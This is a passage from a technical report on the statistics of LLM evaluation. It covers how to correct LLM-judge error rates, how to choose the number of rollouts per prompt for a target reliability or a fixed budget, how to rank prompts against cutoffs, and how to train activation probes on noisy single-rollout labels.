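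Human labels correct a judge's average score better than its individual scores. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to remove each judge's average shift, which lowered the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because it was specific to particular essays.

The labels can also supply the judge's error rates. If a judge accepts a share a of all answers, a share h of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones, the true share of good answers is

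$$\theta = \frac{a-f}{h-f}.$$

If a judge accepts 95% of good answers (h), 30% of bad answers (f) and 60% of all answers, then about 46% of the answers are good. This estimate is more sensitive to errors in the overall acceptance rate when the gap h − f is small. With a gap of 10 percentage points, an error of 2 points in that rate moves the estimate by 20 points.

A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions. The gap was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In this case study, using one set of error rates for both models could produce a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. A probe study can have the same problem across prompts. Comparing the judge's error rates on prompts with high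 and low probe scores would show whether they depend on what the probe measures.

Zhang and Martinez also estimated error rates without labels. Their beta-binomial model treats the number of acceptances per item as drawn from a mixture of two groups, good and bad answers, and allows verdicts on the same item to be correlated. On VerifyBench, the model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value from human labels in 19 of 21 cases, while the intervals from a version that assumed independent verdicts contained it in none.

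The model needs at least five verdicts per item and a judge that accepts good answers more often than bad ones. In seven cases on the harder items, the judge did not meet the second condition, and the model ranked the items worse than chance. Labeling 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of good answers from 0.27 to 0.04 in those cases, and from 0.12 to 0.03 in the other 35. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the labeled items to match the true proportions of good and bad answers. The labels did not improve the ranking of individual items in the 35 cases, because a label on one item can't show whether the judge was wrong about another.

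Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. The savings they measured in practice were smaller. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges with workers' ratings. Calibration removed nearly all of the average bias, but adding judge predictions to a small labeled sample typically gave estimates no more precise than the labels alone.

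## Choosing the number of rollouts

Published estimates of how many rollouts a prompt needs range from two to more than two thousand. Much of this variation comes from differences in the noise ratio, s, and the rest from what the researcher wants to know.

### Two rollouts or thirty

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. The split-half reliability of the ten-answer success rates was between 0.966 and 0.996. Cacioli concludes from the Spearman–Brown formula that two answers per question are enough for a reliability of 0.80, and three for 0.90. The ICCs for a single answer were 0.735 to 0.958. Since s = (1 − ICC)/ICC, the noise ratios were only 0.04 to 0.36. (For the noisiest model, three answers give 0.89, just short of the target.)

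Correctness hardly varied across samples for most of these questions. Cacioli compared an older and a newer model from each of two families, and excluded questions that each model in the pair answered correctly either every time or never. This removed 52% of the questions for the Llama pair and 67% for the Qwen pair.

The remaining questions need more answers each. Llama 3 had an accuracy of 37% and a single-answer ICC of 0.78, so the noise variance averaged 0.22 × 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.051 per question over the full set. All of this variance came from the 952 remaining questions, which averaged 0.108 each. If their average success rate was about 0.4, their s was about 0.8, compared with 0.28 for the full set. A reliability of 0.80 then takes four answers per question instead of two, and 0.90 takes eight instead of three.

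Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found a larger contrast in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They scored answers against rubrics, which are lists of yes/no criteria such as required content or errors to avoid. They sampled 48 answers per prompt, calculated each criterion's pass rate in separate blocks of eight answers, and correlated the rates between blocks. The reliability was 0.94 to 0.96 over all criteria, but only 0.71 to 0.72 over "uncertain" criteria, those with pass rates between 10% and 90% across the 48 answers. The noise ratio was therefore 0.33 to 0.55 for all criteria and 3.1 to 3.3 for the uncertain ones. Reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take three to five answers for the full set and about 30 for the uncertain criteria.

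Psychologists call this effect *restriction of range*. Leaving out prompts with extreme pass rates raises s because it removes most of the variance between prompts and keeps the noisiest ones, since p(1−p) is largest at one half. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, s would be 3.7 and eight answers would have a reliability of 0.68, close to what Yazdani and colleagues measured.

Both reliabilities are correct for their own set of criteria. A probe study needs the reliability for the prompts on which it calculates the correlation. High reliability on a full benchmark is weak evidence of high reliability on prompts of intermediate difficulty. A probe can also score well on the full benchmark just by separating questions the model almost never answers correctly from those it almost always does.

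Spearman's correction does not undo restriction of range, because a narrower range of propensities lowers the true correlation as well as the ceiling. For example, a probe might equal the propensity plus an unrelated error with a variance of 0.03. With the same size of error, it correlates 0.86 with propensity if propensities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.64 if they are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75.

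### Rollouts needed for a target reliability

Solving K/(K+s) = R for K gives the number of rollouts per prompt for a target reliability R:

$$K = \frac{s\,R}{1-R}.$$

| Noise ratio, s | Example | R = 0.50 (ceiling 0.71) | R = 0.80 (0.89) | R = 0.90 (0.95) | R = 0.95 (0.97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.36 | Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | Mostly near 0 or 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
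| 2 | Uniform propensities | 2 | 8 | 18 | 38 |
| 3.3 | Uncertain rubric criteria | 4 | 14 | 30 | 63 |
| 10 | Bunched around 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 190 |

Increasing the reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 takes roughly twice as many rollouts but raises the ceiling only from 0.95 to 0.97.

A pilot study can estimate s from as few as two rollouts per prompt. For 0/1 scores, two rollouts of a prompt disagree with probability 2p(1−p). If d is the share of prompts on which they disagree and m is the average score, then

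$$s \approx \frac{d}{2m(1-m)-d}.$$

Suppose 200 prompts have two rollouts each, half of all answers are right, and the two answers disagree on 66 prompts. Then d is 0.33 and s is 0.33/(0.50 − 0.33) = 1.9. The 95% interval for d is 0.265 to 0.395. The corresponding range for s is 1.1 to 3.8, so a reliability of 0.90 would require between 11 and 34 rollouts. With a pilot of this size, we can distinguish a study that needs 5 rollouts from one that needs 50, but we can't estimate the number much more precisely.

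For a fixed total number of pilot rollouts and normally distributed scores, about s + 2 rollouts per prompt give the most precise estimate of single-rollout reliability, which is four for uniform propensities and twelve for propensities clustered around one half. This result and the formula for d were derived for this report. The pilot prompts should be a random sample of the main study's prompts, because prompts chosen for being interesting would have a different s.

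*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes two methods that give poor estimates. One is to use the variance of the average scores without subtracting the noise that remains in them. With five answers per question, the estimated variance of the differences between two models was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. The other is to run a whole benchmark several times and use only the variation in its total score. In an example with 100 questions and five runs, this estimate of the noise has about 500 times the variance of one that uses the individual questions.

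Wang also gives a starting value of s for researchers without pilot data. On tests of correctness, success rates across questions fitted a Beta distribution with a + b = 1. This gives s = 1, so a reliability of 0.90 takes nine rollouts. Wang fitted these curves to pooled results from models of similar accuracy, which evens out the models' individual strengths, so s may be lower for a single model.

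### Dividing a fixed budget

A high reliability is not always worth paying for. Suppose a researcher can afford B rollouts and wants to know whether a probe is related to propensity at all. With N prompts and K rollouts each, the expected correlation is ρ√(K/(K+s)), where ρ is the true correlation. The standard error of a weak correlation is about 1/√N. Dividing the first by the second and squaring gives

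$$z^2 \approx \frac{N\rho^2K}{K+s}.$$

If prompts cost nothing, N = B/K and

$$z^2 \approx \frac{\rho^2 B}{K+s},$$

which is largest at K = 1. The table uses 1,000 rollouts, s = 2 and a true correlation of 0.20.

| Rollouts per prompt | Prompts | Expected correlation | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.12 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.14 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.17 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.18 | 1.8 |

Ten rollouts per prompt give the highest correlation but the weakest evidence that the correlation differs from zero. Testing for any correlation doesn't require Spearman's correction, because attenuation doesn't change a true correlation of zero.

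Prompts often do cost something. An expert may have to write each one, or the model may have to read a long document before it answers. If a prompt costs as much as c rollouts, then N = B/(K+c), and z² is proportional to K/[(K+s)(K+c)]. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$K = \sqrt{s\,c}.$$

If s = 2 and each prompt uses as much of the budget as eight rollouts (c = 8), four rollouts per prompt is best. Using ten instead lowers z² by 17%, and using one lowers it by 33%, so a rough guess at s and c is good enough. When a researcher has only 200 suitable prompts and can't get more, there is no tradeoff between prompts and rollouts, and every additional rollout helps a little.

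These formulas, also derived for this report, assume that the probe was fixed before the test, that rollouts are independent and use the same amount of compute, and that new prompts come from the same population as the old ones. The last assumption fails if the researcher runs out of good prompts and adds easy ones, because that changes s and the true correlation. The formulas also assume enough successes and failures for the usual standard errors to be valid.

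### Estimating the size of a correlation

Estimating the size of the correlation with propensity requires an estimate of the reliability, which requires at least two rollouts on some of the prompts. The best number of rollouts per prompt then depends on how strong the correlation is. The table gives approximate standard errors of the corrected correlation for 2,000 rollouts, s = 2 and normally distributed scores.

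| Rollouts per prompt | Prompts | True correlation 0.3 | True correlation 0.6 | True correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.096 | 0.069 | 0.024 |

For weak and moderate correlations, the number of prompts matters most, and two to four rollouts per prompt are enough. If a probe tracks propensity almost perfectly, most of the scatter is sampling noise, which more rollouts would reduce. About ten rollouts per prompt are therefore useful when the expected correlation is near the ceiling.

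Comparing two probes is more like detection. If both predict the same scores, noise shrinks both correlations by the same factor. With uniform propensities and one rollout, true correlations of 0.60 and 0.50 become 0.35 and 0.29, so the better probe still has the higher correlation on average. If only the total number of rollouts is limited, it is better to add prompts than rollouts per prompt, as in detection. This holds exactly for the difference in squared error, whose variance has the form (a + b/K)/N. The comparison needs a correction only when the two probes predict different scores, such as those of two different models.

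### Average accuracy and comparisons between models

Much of this arithmetic comes from work on benchmarks, where the aim is to measure a model's average accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population. In the notation used here, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right).$$

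If question difficulty is uniformly distributed, sampling K answers per question multiplies the single-answer variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

These savings apply to a fixed set of questions. Asking twice as many questions once each takes the same number of rollouts as asking every question twice, but it cuts the variance by half instead of a third. If adding a question also uses part of the budget, minimizing Miller's variance for a fixed budget again gives K = √(sc), without assuming weak correlations.

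Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In a true/false test with propensities spread uniformly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero turns every propensity into 0 or 1 and triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of one answer sampled at the ordinary temperature, so the average score is no more precise than with one such answer per question. For single-token answers, Miller recommends using the model's output probabilities.

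Repeated answers help more when two models are compared on the same questions, because subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the question difficulty they share. Wang separated the noise from sampling answers from the noise from sampling questions in such paired comparisons, using many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, and found that the noise from sampling answers was typically larger.

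On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was usually less than half the standard error from sampling answers. For two training runs from the same starting point, tested on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the sampling error. These fractions correspond to noise ratios above 4 and about 36 for the difference between the models.

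Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable if they answer separate samples of questions, once per question. Using the same questions for both lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Whether sampling noise or question noise is larger depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, sampling noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the results may differ for other behaviors.

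### Ranking prompts and applying cutoffs

Some studies need estimates for individual prompts, for instance to tell which of two is harder. If two prompts have propensities of 0.5 and 0.6, each needs about 130 rollouts for their observed success rates to be in the right order 95% of the time. This number doesn't depend on s, because the other prompts in the set don't affect it.

A high reliability for the whole set can hide this problem. To find questions on which a newer model had changed, Cacioli used one standard error for every question, based on the overall reliability. For the Llama pair, any difference of two or more correct answers out of ten counted as a reliable change. But a question with a propensity of 0.5 in both versions would show such a difference about half the time. Cacioli also reports that comparing single greedy answers missed 42% of the questions counted as reliably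 changed, but some of those questions may not have changed at all.

When a cutoff is used to classify problems, sampling noise is most likely to misclassify those near it. Chakma and colleagues found that their lists of hard problems changed when they resampled the same trained model, and they also calculated how many rollouts would make the lists stable. They estimated the distribution of propensities from 128 attempts at each of 1,023 mathematics problems, then used it to predict how much two independent lists would overlap under the same cutoff, a success rate of at most 10%.

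| Attempts per problem | Predicted overlap |
|---|---|
| 8 | 63% |
| 16 | 73% |
| about 40 | 80% |
| 128 | 88% |
| 242 | 90% |
| 2,111 | 95% |

The last two rows go beyond the data used to fit the distribution. To test the method, the researchers fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the answers. They predicted overlaps of 81% and 84% and measured 85% and 87%, within the ranges they had specified. These numbers apply to this model and cutoff. A set with fewer problems near the cutoff would need fewer attempts.

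The overlap also depends on how the attempts are combined. Pooling 128 attempts into one success rate gave an overlap of 88%. Splitting the same number of attempts into four blocks of 32 and keeping only the problems labeled hard in all four gave 79%. Requiring more blocks to agree gradually removes every problem except those the model almost never solves, rather than averaging out the noise.

Labeling a problem "never solved" is also risky. The study that Chakma and colleagues reexamined had excluded problems that earned no reward during training. When they applied the same rule, they excluded 218 problems, but the model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026) reports more stable labels. On four benchmarks, 19% of the questions unsolved after 8 rollouts were solved by the 16th. Only 0.4% of those still unsolved were solved by the 24th, and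 none were solved after that.

The two results can both be right, because a prompt with propensity p fails all K rollouts with probability (1−p)^K. A prompt with a propensity of 0.17 fails all of 16 rollouts about 5% of the time. A prompt with a propensity of 0.02 fails all of 16 rollouts 72% of the time, and all of 128 rollouts 8% of the time. Sixteen rollouts are therefore enough only if few prompts have small but nonzero propensities.

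Unstable labels don't always cause harm in practice. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two versions of the exclusion rule, one of which removed more than five times as much usable training signal as the other. The models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, though the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size.

### Rare behaviors

The best way to measure how often a model does something rare is to spread the rollouts over as many prompts as possible. Suppose a model shows a behavior every time on 1% of prompts and never on the others. A test with 300 prompts and one rollout each will miss the behavior entirely 5% of the time. A test with 30 prompts and ten rollouts each uses the same number of rollouts but will miss it 74% of the time.

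Finding which prompts cause the behavior takes a second stage of rollouts. With the rare-behavior spread from the first section, Beta(0.1, 4.9), prompts that show the behavior on their only rollout have an average propensity of 18%, and the others 1.7%. The researcher can resample all the prompts that showed the behavior and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to represent the whole set. The estimates for individual prompts should use only the new rollouts, because including the first would make propensities look too high for prompts selected for showing the behavior.

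### Training on single rollouts

A probe's training labels can be much noisier than its test labels. Subhnil and colleagues proved a result for partly written answers that also holds for whole prompts, so a probe can learn propensities from labels that are only zeros and ones. This is true whether training minimizes squared error or logistic loss, the usual objective for yes/no labels.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a logistic probe to predict whether individual sampled answers to trivia questions were right, using the activations between the model's reasoning and its answer. On a second trivia set not used in training, the probe's probabilities for Qwen3-14B differed from the actual share of right answers by an average of 1.4 percentage points, and its AUROC was 0.91. But among answers to the same question, it ranked right answers above wrong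 ones only 65% of the time on average. So it mainly estimated how likely the model was to know the answer, which is close to propensity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) also trained probes on the outcomes of individual rollouts, with three rollouts for each of 3,945 forecasting questions. These probes were much better calibrated than the confidence the models stated.

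Noise in training labels still has a cost, which more prompts can offset. For a linear probe with many more training prompts than coefficients, the error from having limited training data is proportional to

$$\frac{u+\sigma^2/K}{N},$$

where σ² is the noise variance of one rollout and u is the variance in propensity that the activations cannot predict. With a fixed number of rollouts and free prompts, K = 1 is again best. If propensities are uniform and the activations can predict 60% of their variance, using five rollouts on a fifth as many prompts increases this error by two thirds. The penalty is smaller when σ² is very large compared with u.

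The length of a model's answer may be such a case, because a few answers are far longer than the rest. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict length from the activations at the end of the prompt. They used either the median length of several answers or the whole distribution of lengths as labels. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the average error was 64 tokens for the best earlier method, 61 with medians and 57 with distributions. Some of the gain may come from how they turned the network's output into a single length.

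Training on more precise labels does not always produce a better model. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned language models to state their confidence, training them to match either the probe's scores or the share of right answers among 20 samples. The 20-sample shares were better estimates of accuracy, but the models trained on them were less well calibrated. They suggest that the shares include variation that the model's activations do not encode, so the model can only memorize it.

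Averaged labels can also measure the wrong quantity. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trained models to judge whether each step of a solution is correct, using labels based on eight continuations from that step. One kind of label was the share of continuations that reached the right answer, and the other was whether any of them did. The two performed about equally well on unfiltered data, but the yes/no labels were clearly better after filtering. A correct step on a hard problem may lead to the right answer only one time in eight, so the share measures how likely the model is to solve the problem from that step, not whether the step is correct.

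Averaging helps when the target is itself a distribution. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained a language model to predict how people label pairs of sentences. Training on the distribution of people's labels instead of one label per item raised accuracy from 68% to 74% and the correlation between predicted and actual uncertainty from 0.28 to 0.50. If the single labels were majority votes, as is common in such datasets, part of this gain does not come from reducing noise, because a majority vote hides how divided people were. Randomly drawn labels would preserve the proportions on average.
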